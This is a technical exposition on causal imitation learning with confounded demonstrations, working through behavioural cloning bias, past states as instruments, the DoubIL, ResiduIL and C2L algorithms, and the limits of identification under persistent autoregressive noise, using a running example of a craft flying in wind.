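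With κ known, the bound can be computed. For the clone, ε is 0.375, so the bound over 100 steps is 0.5 × 4/3 × 0.375 × 10,000 = 2,500. This is uninformative, because no policy can fall behind by more than 200. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 requires ε = 0.0015, which means knowing the slope to within 0.001. With the previous state as instrument and one step used from each flight, getting the standard error that low would take nearly 900,000 flights. The running example does not need such precision, because half of any deviation disappears at each step under the expert's rule, so the loss from a slightly wrong slope grows in proportion to T rather than T². The theorem is useful for its qualitative result that the loss goes to zero as the projected error does. Cloning lacks this property even with unlimited data.

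### What the proof assumes

The theorem requires a deterministic expert, one who always intends the same action in the same state. Suppose a pilot passes a tree on the left half the time and on the right the other half. The average intended action points at the tree, so a learner that recovers this average exactly will hit it. If the pilot also sticks to the chosen side for several steps, the choice acts like a lasting disturbance that also affected past states, so those states are no longer valid instruments. Swamy and colleagues leave experts who vary their actions to future work.

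The value function raises a more technical problem. The proof writes Q as a function of the state and the executed action, but the future also depends on the gust that carries over. Two flights can both be exactly on the line and execute an action of 0, with u(t−1) = −1 and u(t) = 1 in the first and the signs reversed in the second. Both craft stay on the line, but the next action averages +1 in the first flight and −1 in the second, so no single value of Q(0, 0) is right for both.

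The standard proof of the lemma, as *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) presents it, gives each state one value regardless of how the system got there. This works because the paper's policies depend only on the current state. For policies with memory, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) expands the state to include the history before applying the lemma, and *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) proves a version for processes with memory.

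For the wind, it is enough to add u(t−1) to the state. The lemma then holds, but step 2 of the proof needs to change. Suppose the expert intends δ more than the learner. To execute the same action, the learner needs a fresh gust that is δ stronger. That gust also enters its next action, so the following gust has to be δ weaker, the one after that δ stronger, and so on to the end of the flight. With normal draws, n such shifts are as noticeable as a single shift of δ√n. For draws with variance 1 and evenly spread errors, adding up the steps gives a bound of about

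0.21 κ ε T^2.5.

Over 100 steps, this is about four times the published figure. The loss still goes to zero as the projected error goes to zero, so the qualitative conclusion holds, but the published proof does not establish the factor T².

### Flying in a different wind

The theorem also assumes that the learner faces the same noise distribution as the expert did. Swamy and colleagues consider a different distribution, such as a new wind, in a footnote. If the recordings cover every state the learner reaches in the new wind, and the learner's projected error is zero, it does exactly as well as the expert would have done in that wind.

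The table gives the state's variance in the running example, both for a learner that has found the expert's rule and for the clone.

| Wind during deployment | Expert's rule, −0.5 s | Clone, −0.25 s |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded, u(t) + u(t−1) | 4 | 8 |
| Same pattern, twice as strong | 16 | 32 |
| Fresh at every step, variance 2 | 2.67 | 4.57 |
| Reversing, u(t) − u(t−1) | 1.33 | 1.14 |

In the last row, the clone flies straighter than the expert. Each gust there reverses a step later and undoes much of the deviation, so the clone's weaker correction works better.

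Requiring the recordings to cover the new states is demanding. In wind twice as strong, a position 12 units off the line is three standard deviations out, which is unusual but will happen on long flights. In the recordings, the same position is six standard deviations out, and with normal draws it would occur about once in 500 million steps. A straight line fitted near the centre still gives the right action at that position, but a neural network may not.

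### Reading the gap between two policies

A learner that has fitted both policies can subtract one from the other. If the instrument is valid and the data are unlimited, what remains is the average noise at each state, the term that biases cloning. Lemma 6.1 of the 2022 paper states this as

cloned policy at s − instrumented policy at s = E[u(t−1) | s(t) = s].

The left side comes from the recordings, and the right side is the average of an unrecorded gust. In the running example, the difference is 0.25 s. Swamy and colleagues propose using this difference to test for lasting noise and to find where the noise distorts the data most. They advise suspecting such noise if the two policies "greatly differ" in a large enough dataset, but set no threshold.

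Economists have one in the Durbin-Wu-Hausman test, which grew out of papers from 1954, 1973 and 1978. It makes the same comparison for a single coefficient. Guo, Kang and colleagues (2016), in *Testing Endogeneity with High Dimensional Covariates*, give the statistic as

(instrumental estimate − ordinary estimate)² / (variance of instrumental estimate − variance of ordinary estimate).

Without confounding, both estimates are right on average and differ only by chance, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 in 5 per cent of samples. In the running example with 100 flights, the long-run values give 0.25² / (0.0089 − 0.0050), or about 16, so the test will usually detect the wind. With s(t−4) as the instrument, the figure is only 0.11, and it would take about 3,500 flights to reach 3.84. Guo and colleagues prove that as the number of other recorded variables grows, the test keeps its rate of false alarms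 but becomes less likely to detect real confounding.

A single coefficient can also miss confounding that pushes the action one way in some states and the opposite way in others. For this case, *Empirical Decomposition of the IV-OLS Gap with Heterogeneous and Nonlinear Effects* (2021) points to a 2007 test by Blundell and Horowitz that does not assume a particular shape for the function. That test is closer to the state-by-state comparison in Lemma 6.1.

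All of these comparisons assume that the instrument is valid. Guo and colleagues warn that the Durbin-Wu-Hausman test will usually fail with an invalid instrument, because the instrumental estimate is then wrong even without confounding. Suppose a pilot intends −0.5 s(t) − 0.1 s(t−1) and each disturbance lasts only one step. Cloning gives a slope of −0.55, while the instrument s(t−1) gives −0.72. The pilot's reaction to the previous position causes this gap of 0.17, which looks just like the effect of persistent wind.

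An invalid instrument can also hide some or all of the confounding. When each gust lasts three steps, cloning gives −0.16 and using s(t−1) as the instrument gives −0.34, so the gap is 0.18 s, but the true distortion is 0.34 s. With a second position sensor as the instrument, both estimates are −0.25, so there is no gap.

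## The two algorithms of 2022, DoubIL and ResiduIL, and their tests

Swamy and colleagues built two learning algorithms, DoubIL and ResiduIL, that use the past state as an instrument. Swamy describes their shared idea as a regression from the current state given the previous state to the current action given the previous state. DoubIL adapts DeepIV and uses a simulator to produce the first of these conditional quantities. ResiduIL adapts the AGMM game and needs only the recorded demonstrations, because it doesn't model that quantity.

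### DoubIL: clone, simulate, clone again

DoubIL takes its name from its two rounds of imitation learning. As Swamy and colleagues print it, the algorithm has three steps.

1. Clone a first policy, π₁, from the recorded states and actions by maximum likelihood. It gives a distribution of actions at each state, not just an average.
2. For each recorded state s(t−1), draw an action from π₁ and let the simulator compute the next state, s̃(t). Pair this simulated state with the recorded action a(t).
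3. Fit a second policy to these pairs by least squares, and keep it.

The first stage uses the clone, despite its known bias, because this stage has to reproduce how the craft actually moved from s(t−1), wind included, and the clone describes exactly that. In the running example, π₁ has a slope of −0.25 and a scatter of variance 1.75, so the simulated state averages 0.75 s(t−1) and has a total variance of 4, like the real one. The expert's true rule would do worse, because it would put the average next state at 0.5 s(t−1) and give the final policy a slope of −0.75.

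The simulator only has to compute the next state from a state and an executed action. It contains no wind, because the scatter of π₁ already supplies it. Swamy and colleagues point out that, without wind, the simulator can't also be used to run the learner repeatedly until its flights look like the recorded ones. The expert's own rule would not match them, because in the running example it would bring the craft to the line and keep it there, while the recorded positions have a variance of 4. The policy that reproduces the recorded state-action pairs in a windless simulator is −0.25 s plus fresh noise of variance 1.75, so this approach would return the clone. In their conference slides, they mark such online methods as inconsistent and put a question mark beside the idea of a hybrid with instruments.

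Without a simulator, a learner could directly model how s(t) depends on s(t−1), as DeepIV does. Swamy and colleagues expect this approach to need far more data when actions have fewer components than states, as is usual in robotics.

### The single-draw error

Swamy and colleagues justify the last step by noting, correctly, that the simulated state and the recorded action share no noise. But this does not imply their conclusion that the average recorded action at a simulated state is the interventional policy.

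The expert reacted to the real state, not the simulated one. Both start from s(t−1), but the gusts that follow differ. Among pairs with a simulated state of 4, the previous states average 3, so the real states in the recordings averaged 2.25 and the expert's actions averaged −1.125. The regression assigns this average action to state 4, which gives a slope of −0.28. Random error in a regression's input flattens the slope, an effect statisticians call attenuation.

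This is the same single-draw problem as in DeepIV. Using two independent draws per record would restore the slope of −0.5, as would using the mean simulated state, 0.75 s(t−1), as in two-stage least squares. The printed algorithm is therefore correct only if π₁(s) means the average action, the dynamics are deterministic, and both the policy and the dynamics are linear. In the original wind, the policy with slope −0.28 has a state variance of 7.1, compared with 8 for the clone and 4 for the expert.

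The printed version does worse than cloning when the expert corrects more strongly. If the expert cancels a fraction k of the distance, cloning learns a coefficient of −k/2, while the printed version's regression on a single draw learns −k(1 − k/2)².

| Expert's slope | Cloning | Regression on one draw | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.1 |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.28 | −0.5 |
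| −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −1 |

The values in the two middle columns cross where the expert cancels about 59 per cent of the distance. When the expert cancels more than that, the previous state predicts too little of the current one, and attenuation causes more error than the wind did.

The experiments did not use the printed step. In the paper's appendix, Swamy and colleagues give a different loss, which multiplies two estimates of the average error at each previous state. They compute the two estimates from independent sets of simulated states, and treat the first as a constant when they take the gradient. For a policy −b s with one draw in each set, s̃₁ and s̃₂, the gradient in b averages zero when

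E[(a(t) + b s̃₁) s̃₂] = −1.125 + b E[s̃₁ s̃₂] = 0.

Independent draws share only the part that comes from s(t−1), so E[s̃₁ s̃₂] = 2.25 and b = 0.5. The experiments used four draws per set for two tasks and eight for the third.

The difference also affects the paper's guarantee for DoubIL, which bounds the projected error by √δ + √ε. Here δ is the error of the simulated averages, and the paper describes ε as the mean squared error of the second stage. If ε is the error on individual actions, it can't go to zero, because those actions contain the wind. In the running example it stays above 1.68 even with a perfect simulator, so the bound is at least 1.3, more than three times the projected error of the plain clone. The bound is useful only if ε measures the mismatch between averages, as it does in the DeepIV result from which the paper derives the bound.

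Anyone who implements DoubIL from the algorithm box will get the flawed version. Zeng and colleagues, who extended DoubIL to longer-lasting noise in 2025, also print the flawed step, an ordinary regression of recorded actions on single simulated states.

### Two further demands on the simulation

When the policy is curved, the noise simulated in the first stage must have the right variance. To save computation, Swamy and colleagues learned only the mean of π₁ and added normal noise, which they describe as "appropriately scaled". For the pilot's second control, whose intended setting is −0.05 s³, DoubIL with independent draws recovers −0.05 if the simulated noise has the correct variance of 1.75. A variance of 1 would give −0.059. The wind's own variance of 2 is too large, because the clone already predicts part of the wind from the state, and would give −0.048. Swamy and colleagues add that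 noise with a more complicated distribution would require a different first-stage method.

Extending DoubIL to longer-lasting noise takes more than using an earlier state as the instrument, although Swamy and colleagues write that both algorithms extend naturally in this way. DoubIL then has to simulate several steps, and a clone that sees only the current state no longer reproduces how the craft moved. If each gust lasts three steps, for example, the nearest valid instrument is s(t−2). The recorded states at step t average 0.56 s(t−2), but simulating two steps with the clone gives an average of 0.71 s(t−2), because the clone draws its second action without regard to the gust that shaped the first. Even with independent draws, DoubIL then ends at −0.39 instead of −0.5. Zeng and colleagues' formula for the simulated state chains one-step clones in this way. Letting the clone see everything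 recorded since s(t−2), or learning the two-step transition directly, corrects the problem.

### ResiduIL: a game on the recordings

ResiduIL applies the AGMM game to consecutive steps of a demonstration. The adversary takes the previous state as input and is trained to predict the policy's average error given that state, which is the residual that gives the algorithm its name.

For a linear policy −b s and a linear adversary c s(t−1), the payoff in the running example is, as before,

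6c(b − 0.5) − 4c².

The gradient in b is 6c, and the gradient in c is 6(b − 0.5) − 8c. Both are zero only when c = 0 and b = 0.5, so the only stationary point is the expert's rule, −0.5 s.

To get there, ResiduIL takes optimistic gradient steps. An ordinary step follows the current gradient. An optimistic step follows twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which amounts to guessing the next gradient by assuming that the latest change will repeat. With step size η, the updates are

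b ← b − η (2 × current gradient in b − previous gradient in b)

c ← c + η (2 × current gradient in c − previous gradient in c).

The previous gradients start at zero. With a step size η of 0.05, the example starts from the clone, b = 0.25, and an idle adversary, c = 0. In the first round, the gradient in b is zero, so the policy does not change. The gradient in c is −1.5, which moves c to −0.15. In the second round, the gradient in b is 6 × −0.15 = −0.9, so b rises by 2 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.09.

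| Updates | Policy slope, −b | Adversary, c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| 2 | −0.34 | −0.105 |
| 3 | −0.358 | −0.102 |
| 5 | −0.417 | −0.086 |
| 10 | −0.491 | −0.029 |

The slope then overshoots to about −0.506 and settles at −0.5.

The case for optimistic steps rests on results for games without the squared penalty. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proves that when the payoff is the product of the two players' choices, ordinary gradient steps diverge from any nonzero start, while optimistic steps end close to the solution. *Interaction Matters* (2018) shows that optimistic steps approach the solution exponentially fast in a wider class of such games. Both results apply to the last pair of strategies rather than an average over the whole run, which is useful for neural networks because averaging the weights of many networks may not give a sensible policy.

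ResiduIL's payoff contains the penalty, and in the running example optimistic steps work only up to a step size of about 0.11, half the limit for ordinary steps. Optimism is therefore a precaution for cases in which the penalty damps the game too little. Neither proof applies to neural networks. The experiments also used an optimistic variant of Adam, a common training method that rescales each gradient by the size of recent gradients. At the published settings, the rescaling depends almost entirely on the current gradient, so each gradient affects the update mainly through its direction.

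### A share of cloning in the loss

For LunarLander, one of the three tasks, ResiduIL added the cloning loss (the ordinary squared prediction error) to the policy's objective with a weight of 0.05. The appendix lists this term as a "BC regularizer", with a weight of zero in the other two tasks.

The term pulls the answer back towards the clone, and more data does not weaken the pull. For the running example, the policy then minimises

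2.25 (b − 0.5)² + 0.05 (4b² − 2b + 2),

where the first part is the squared projected error and the bracket in the second is the cloning loss. The minimum is at b = 0.48, so the cost is small. It grows quickly when the instrument is weak, because the projected error then changes little with b. With s(t−4) as the instrument, 2.25 becomes 0.035, and the same weight of 0.05 gives a slope of −0.29, which is nearly the clone's.

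Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.algorithms.causal_bc_algorithm* (2022), a separate implementation of ResiduIL, sets the weight to 0.05 by default. A user who keeps the default with a long noise horizon would risk this outcome. The algorithm adds little to cloning. A second network receives the observation from one step earlier, and its output multiplies the policy's error. The code fixes the lag at one step, so handling longer-lasting noise requires changing the program as well as the settings.

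### Choosing between them

In the linear running example, DoubIL with independent draws and ResiduIL without the cloning term both reduce to the ratio estimator, so they return the same slope with the same sampling error on the same recordings. With neural networks, the two algorithms have different requirements.

| | DoubIL | ResiduIL |
|---|---|---|
| Needs besides the recordings | A simulator that can start from any recorded state | Nothing |
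| Has to learn | The distribution of executed actions, then the policy | The policy and an adversary |
| Training | Two regressions, one after the other | A game that may oscillate |
| Noise lasting more than two steps | Simulate several steps with a policy that sees the history | Give the adversary an earlier state |
| Bound on the projected error | √δ + √ε | √ε |

The two bounds use ε for different quantities, so the shorter bound is not necessarily better. In DoubIL's bound, ε is the remaining error of the second regression, while in ResiduIL's it is how far from an equilibrium training stopped. An engineer can check the regression error on held-out data, but the distance from equilibrium is harder to check because doing so requires the best possible adversary, which training may not have found. Theorem 5.1 turns either bound into a limit on lost reward.

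If the simulator models the craft's motion inaccurately, DoubIL has an added error that ResiduIL does not. With a good simulator, DoubIL's training is easier to diagnose than ResiduIL's. ResiduIL is more practical for recordings of people driving or handling objects, where accurate simulators are rare.

### The experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested both algorithms against behavioural cloning on three simulated tasks. In LunarLander, a small spacecraft has to land. HalfCheetah is a two-legged running robot that moves in a vertical plane, and Ant is a four-legged robot. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, the researchers added two draws from a normal distribution to the expert's action, a new one and the one from the previous step, as in the running example. Each draw had a standard deviation of 0.5 on LunarLander, 3 on HalfCheetah and 2 on Ant.

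They also simplified LunarLander by keeping the ground the same in every flight, switching off the simulator's own random disturbance, and removing the craft's legs. The recordings leave out the state of the leg joints, so with the legs on, the recorded state would not have determined what happens next.

Each learner received between 10 and 50 demonstrations and trained for 50,000 steps, and the researchers repeated every run four times. They used up to four measures:

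- the squared difference between the learner's action and the expert's intended action, on states from the expert's noisy runs;
- the same difference on states from expert runs without noise;
- the total reward when the learner runs with the noise;
- the total reward when it runs without.

The first measure requires the expert's intended action, which the experimenters can get only because they have the expert policy itself. Nobody could compute this measure from real recordings. For LunarLander, the paper reports only the two differences in action, so it does not show whether the learners landed the craft any better.

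Both algorithms came closer to the expert's intended actions than cloning did on LunarLander, most clearly with few demonstrations. On HalfCheetah and Ant, they beat cloning on all four measures. With enough data they nearly matched the expert's reward under noise. Swamy, in an account from December 2022, described them as matching it. The paper presents these results as curves without a table of values, but *CausIL*, the code Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues released with it, includes programs to retrain the experts and all three learners, so others can generate the numbers.

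On the HalfCheetah graphs, rewards under noise lie between roughly −6,000 and −4,000, including the expert's, while the scale for the noise-free results reaches about 0. On the Ant graphs, rewards under noise lie between roughly −3,000 and −2,000, and the noise-free scale reaches about 500. The noise was therefore strong enough to make even the expert perform badly, so a learner that matches the expert under noise does not necessarily perform well. The noise-free results are more informative because they test the learner's policy without the noise that affected the demonstrations.

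The differences in action are harder to interpret. The values in the LunarLander graph reach about 100, although the average square of the persistent noise is only 0.25 for each component of the action. The plotted values are probably sums over many steps, so we can use them to rank the methods but not to judge how large the errors are.

On LunarLander, the advantage over cloning was clearest with the fewest demonstrations, whereas confounding predicts that it should grow with their number. Cloning's bias stays the same as data accumulate, while the error of an instrumental estimate shrinks. In the running example, with one step from each of 10 flights, the large-sample formulas give a typical slope error of 0.33 for cloning and 0.30 for the instrument. With 100 flights, the errors are 0.26 and 0.09. The LunarLander result therefore suggests a second cause. Cloning may have overfitted the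 small datasets by memorising individual gusts. DoubIL trained on simulated states, and ResiduIL used a learning rate one sixth of cloning's, and either difference could have reduced overfitting. Repeating the experiment with fresh noise at every step would separate the two causes. This would remove the confounding, so any remaining advantage would suggest reduced overfitting.

Swamy and colleagues also used LunarLander to try out their test for confounding, which subtracts the instrumented policy from the clone. They mapped the size of the difference over the craft's positions and found it was largest near the centre. They already knew that the data were confounded, so the map illustrates the test but does not measure how often it gives a false positive.

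Because the researchers generated the noise themselves, the previous state was a valid instrument by construction. The noise was additive and lasted exactly two steps, and the expert reacted only to the recorded state. The theory leaves open whether neural networks trained in these two ways can recover a policy for a robot with many joints from a few dozen demonstrations. The experiments show that they can when the assumptions hold, but provide no evidence that the assumptions hold for a human pilot in real wind. The two algorithms were also compared only with cloning, which was bound to be biased on such data.

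Later tests, also in simulation, relaxed the assumptions one at a time. Shao and colleagues found that when the expert also reacts to something missing from the recordings, ResiduIL still removes much of the noise but earns less reward than a method that uses the history. Zeng and colleagues left the algorithms unchanged but let each disturbance affect three successive actions instead of two. Both DoubIL and ResiduIL performed markedly worse, as one would expect when s(t−1) is no longer a valid instrument.

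## How far back to reach, and noise that never dies out: 2022 to 2025

The previous state is a valid instrument only if each gust affects no more than two consecutive actions. For longer gusts, Swamy and colleagues advise using a state further back. The learner has to know how far back to go, and if the noise fades without ever ending, there may be no past state far enough back.

### Counting the steps

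To study longer gusts, Swamy and colleagues let the current action contain the last H draws as well as the fresh one:

a(t) = π_E(s(t)) + u(t) + u(t−1) + … + u(t−H).

An action affects the state one step later, so the state s(t−j) contains draws only up to u(t−j−1). The oldest draw in the current disturbance is u(t−H). The state s(t−H+1) contains that draw, but s(t−H) contains draws only up to u(t−H−1), so s(t−H) is the most recent state that is a valid instrument.

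Later papers count how long the noise persists differently. Shao and colleagues use the noise horizon, k, which equals H + 1 because disturbances made of H + 1 draws share none once they are H + 1 steps apart. In the equations of Zeng and colleagues, τ is the number of earlier draws in the current action, so τ = H. They write that their model reduces to the 2022 one when τ = 2, but by their equation this happens at τ = 1. The 2 probably comes from the names of their settings, 2-TCN and 3-TCN, where the number is how many actions each draw affects.

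| Actions each gust affects | H | k | τ, by the equation | Nearest valid past state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | s(t−1) |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | s(t−2) |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | s(t−3) |

Shao and colleagues use the history up to s(t−k) as their instrument, one step further back than the table requires. Their test problems need that extra step. In their model of airline pricing, the state is the recorded profit, and the operating cost at step t changes the profit recorded at that step. Each past state therefore contains the disturbance from its own step. This also happens in the economists' models of lagged variables, but not in flight.

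Read literally, their definition requires only that disturbances exactly k steps apart be independent, which isn't enough to make s(t−k) a valid instrument. If each gust returned three steps later, giving the noise u(t) + u(t−3), disturbances one or two steps apart would be independent. But s(t−1) and s(t−2) both contain u(t−3), so neither is a valid instrument. The disturbance has to be independent of everything k or more steps earlier.

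Shao and colleagues point out that any upper bound on the horizon gives a valid instrument, so counting too many steps does not bias the estimate, but it makes it less precise. In the running example, each unnecessary step back halves the covariance between instrument and state, so the learner needs four times as many flights for the same standard error.

### What the extra distance costs

Shao and colleagues prove that ill-posedness never decreases as the instrument moves further back in time. The history up to an earlier step is part of the history up to a later one, so the average prediction error given the shorter history is an average of the errors given the longer one, and averaging cannot increase their mean square. Moving the instrument back therefore lowers the projected error of any wrong policy or leaves it the same. The policy's true error doesn't change, so the ratio of true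 to projected error cannot fall.

The proof keeps the data fixed and changes only the instrument. When the gusts last longer, the data also change, and the ill-posedness is smaller. The table gives the ill-posedness of linear policies in the running example, first for gusts that extend H steps back, and then for the original two-step gusts with an instrument further back than necessary.

| Instrument | Gusts that require this instrument | Two-step gusts |
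|---|---|---|
| s(t−1) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| s(t−2) | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| s(t−3) | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| s(t−5) | 3.6 | 21 |

Long gusts make successive states more alike, which partly makes up for having to reach further back. An engineer who guesses five steps when one would be enough doesn't get this benefit.

Swamy and colleagues measured this effect in a second system, a brick sliding on a frozen lake. The state is the brick's position and speed, the action is a push, and each step lasts 0.1 time units. The expert is the controller that minimises the sum of squared position, squared speed and a tenth of the squared push. In 1,000 simulated runs of 200 steps with normally distributed noise, their eigenvalue bound on ill-posedness rose as they increased H.

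The result appears only as a graph, but it can be recalculated from the published matrices. Once the system has settled, the bound is about 1.7 for H = 1, 2.3 for H = 2, 7.6 for H = 5 and 41 for H = 10. Since the limit on lost reward in Theorem 5.1 is proportional to ill-posedness, the guarantee at H = 10 is about 25 times weaker than at H = 1.

The true deterioration is milder: at H = 5, the exact ill-posedness of linear policies is about 2.6, a third of the bound. The bound is loose because it compares different directions of the state and leaves out the draws that the two states share. Nobody trained a policy on the brick, so the experiment shows how the guarantee weakens but not how much worse a learner would do.

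### Letting the data choose the lag

An engineer rarely knows the horizon H. Shao and colleagues write that users generally cannot verify it from the data and must choose it from their knowledge of the task, with indirect tests as a check. Zeng and colleagues propose to find it from the recordings with C2L (Confounded Causal Imitation Learning), which first searches for a valid past state and then uses that state to learn a policy.

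The search tests one candidate at a time. For a candidate s(t−j), the learner fits a policy l whose prediction errors average zero at every value of the candidate, which is the moment condition. It then computes the remainder

R = a(t) − l(s(t))

and asks whether R is independent of s(t−j). This demands more than the moment condition. Errors that average zero everywhere can still be widely scattered at some values of the candidate and tightly bunched at others, and independence rules that out.

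If the candidate is valid and strong enough to determine the policy, l is the expert's policy and the remainder is the disturbance, which is independent of the candidate. Such a candidate therefore always passes, given unlimited data. If the candidate is invalid, l is wrong, and the remainder contains the difference between the expert's policy and l, which depends on the state. This difference usually makes R depend on the candidate.

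Zeng and colleagues prove that the trace disappears when everything is linear and normally distributed. In the running example with gusts that affect three actions, the invalid candidate s(t−1) gives a slope of −0.34, so the remainder is a(t) + 0.34 s(t). The fit makes the covariance between this remainder and s(t−1) exactly zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so s(t−1) passes the test even though the slope is wrong, and any other candidate would pass for the same reason.

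With other distributions, two variables can have zero covariance and still be dependent. Suppose the draws follow an exponential distribution shifted to average zero, so that most are mildly negative and a few are strongly positive. The slope is still −0.34 and the remainder's covariance with s(t−1) is still zero, but the square of the remainder now has a correlation of 0.11 with s(t−1). This is because a large value of s(t−1) often comes from a rare strong gust, and part of that gust is still in the remainder. Detecting this one correlation four times out of five would take about 600 flights. For linear systems, Zeng and colleagues prove that the independence test separates valid from invalid candidates if at least one hidden draw that affects the state, or the state's own noise, is not normally distributed.

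The result extends to nonlinear systems under a different assumption. Whenever l differs from the expert's policy, a certain second derivative of the logarithm of the joint density of R and the candidate must not be zero. For smooth densities, that derivative is zero everywhere exactly when the two are independent, so the assumption comes close to stating that a wrong policy is always detectable, which is what the theorem should prove. The assumption is plausible for many nonlinear systems, but an engineer cannot check it without already knowing the expert's policy.

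### How the search works in practice

The search starts with s(t−1) and moves back one step at a time, up to a maximum that the user sets. It tests each candidate with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, a kernel-based measure of dependence, and returns the first one the test does not reject. Each candidate needs its own fit because the definition ties l to the candidate. The learner then trains a policy with either a multi-step version of DoubIL or ResiduIL, where the adversary in ResiduIL takes the chosen state as input.

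Because the search stops at the first candidate that passes, its outcome depends on the power of the test. With few flights, the test may miss the dependence and wrongly accept s(t−1), which leaves the bias in place. In a linear system with normal noise, the search will nearly always return s(t−1), however long the gusts last. A false alarm does less damage, because the search then moves to an earlier state that is also a valid instrument, though a weaker one. If the test has a 5 per cent false alarm rate, that rate will stay at about 5 per cent even with unlimited data.

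Zeng and colleagues tested the search on LunarLander, HalfCheetah and Ant, the three tasks of the 2022 experiments. They varied the number of demonstrations from 10 to 50 and the duration of the confounding from 3 to 7 steps, and they used seven noise distributions, including normal, uniform and lognormal. With enough demonstrations, the search picked a correct instrument more than 80 per cent of the time in every setting, and about 90 per cent of the time on HalfCheetah and Ant. Its accuracy changed little when the confounding lasted longer.

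The default noise in these experiments was normally distributed, and with such noise the test has no power in a linear system. The results are consistent with the theory because the simulated robots and their neural-network experts are nonlinear, and normal noise passing through a nonlinear system produces states that are not normal. But the success then depends on the second-derivative assumption and on how far each system's nonlinearity makes the states depart from a normal distribution. It may not carry over to a drone that hovers near one point, where the dynamics and the pilot's corrections are close to linear.

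With the chosen instrument, C2L matched the expert's actions more closely and earned more reward than cloning, DoubIL and ResiduIL on all three tasks, most clearly with few demonstrations. DoubIL and ResiduIL use s(t−1) by default, so a method with a valid state as its instrument should beat them. Giving ResiduIL the correct state by hand would show how close the search comes to the best achievable result.

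C2L also did better in what Zeng and colleagues call unconfounded settings, and this is harder to explain. If the phrase means that the policies learned from windy demonstrations and then ran in still air, the gain is expected, since a better estimate of the expert's rule helps there too. If it means that the demonstrations contained no lasting noise, cloning was already right on average and s(t−1) was a valid instrument. The offline version of C2L would then be the same method as ResiduIL, with the same instrument or a weaker one. Any gain over ResiduIL would have to come from the training settings, which could also explain part of the gain under confounding.

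Even when an engineer cannot test a single candidate instrument, they can compare several, as in the Sargan-Hansen test. When the noise has a finite horizon, the estimates stop changing once the lag is long enough for the instrument to be valid. With three-step gusts, for example, s(t−2) and every earlier state give an estimate of −0.5. The engineer could plot the estimates against the lag and look for where they level off.

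### When the noise never ends

With autoregressive noise, every past state contains something of the current disturbance. In the running example, write that disturbance as

n(t) = ρ n(t−1) + e(t),

where e(t) is a fresh shock. The table gives the slopes that cloning and the lagged instruments find with unlimited data. The expert's slope is −0.5 throughout.

| ρ | Cloning | s(t−1) | s(t−2) | s(t−3) | s(t−5) | Limit for distant lags |
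|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.42 | −0.46 | −0.48 | −0.49 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.31 | −0.36 | −0.39 | −0.43 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.07 | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.19 | −0.2 |

Reaching further back removes nearly all of the error when ρ = 0.3, but when ρ = 0.8 the estimates improve at first and then settle at −0.2.

The reason lies in how fast two things fade. Let φ be the share of the distance that the expert leaves uncorrected at each step, here 0.5, and let C be the covariance of the state with the disturbance at the same step. The instrument's covariance with the current disturbance, which is the source of the error, shrinks with the noise:

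Cov(s(t−j), n(t)) = ρ^j C.

Its covariance with the current state has two parts, one for each way in which the past persists:

Cov(s(t−j), s(t)) = A φ^j + B ρ^j, with B = C / (ρ − φ).

The first part comes from distance that the expert has not yet corrected, and the second comes from wind that is still blowing. A is set so that the sum equals the variance of the state at j = 0. The formula takes a slightly different form when ρ and φ are equal. The error in the slope is the first covariance divided by the second.

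If the noise fades faster than the uncorrected distance (ρ < φ), the φ^j part dominates at long lags and the error shrinks towards zero like (ρ/φ)^j. If the noise fades more slowly, the ρ^j part dominates and cancels against the ρ^j in the numerator, leaving an error of C / B = ρ − φ. For ρ = 0.8 the error is 0.3, which turns −0.5 into −0.2. If ρ = φ, the error still goes to zero, but only in proportion to 1/j.

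So longer lags remove the bias only if the noise fades at least as fast as the system does under the expert's control. This condition is easier to meet when the expert corrects gently. If the expert cancels a tenth of the distance, φ is 0.9 and distant lags work even with ρ = 0.8. But φ falls to 0.1 when the expert cancels 90 per cent, and almost any persistent wind then fades too slowly.

When the noise fades faster, the learner still has to trade bias against precision. With ρ = 0.3 and one step from each of 100 flights, the standard error is about 0.10 for s(t−1), 0.18 for s(t−2) and 0.33 for s(t−3). Although s(t−1) has the largest bias, it gives the smallest typical error up to about 400 flights. From there to about 6,000 flights, s(t−2) gives the smallest.

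Comparing estimates from different lags can expose the problem. With ρ = 0.8, s(t−1) gives −0.13 and s(t−3) gives −0.18, a difference that about 500 flights would be enough to detect four times out of five. But an engineer who responded by using longer lags would soon find that the estimates agree. Those from s(t−5) and s(t−6) differ by only 0.003, while each has a standard error of about 0.1 with 100 flights. The estimates level off, as they do under a finite horizon, but at the wrong value. At long lags they approach −(1 − ρ), which depends on the wind and not on the expert.

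### Two experts, one recording

The value −0.2 is also the right answer for somebody else. Imagine a second expert who intends to cancel only a fifth of the distance, in a wind with ρ = 0.5. For the first expert, the previous disturbance is n(t−1) = s(t) − 0.5 s(t−1), and substituting this into the equations of motion gives

s(t+1) = 1.3 s(t) − 0.4 s(t−1) + e(t).

The second expert's flights follow the same equation, because swapping 0.8 and 0.5 between the expert and the wind does not change it. Given the same shocks, the two experts produce identical states at every step. Their actions are also identical, since each action is the difference between successive states.

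No method can use the recordings to tell these experts apart, regardless of the number of flights or the distribution of the shocks. The independence test of Zeng and colleagues also fails here, whether or not the noise is normal. Shao and colleagues state the general point briefly when they justify their finite horizon, and the example shows that the difficulty is fundamental for autoregressive noise. Using a distant lag means assuming that the slower of the two fading processes comes from the expert's control and the faster one from the wind, which is true for the second expert but not the first.

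Outside information on whether gusts keep 80 or 50 per cent of their strength from one step to the next would settle the matter. It could come from a wind gauge that wasn't on the recorded flights, provided the wind was of the same kind.

### Controlling for the past

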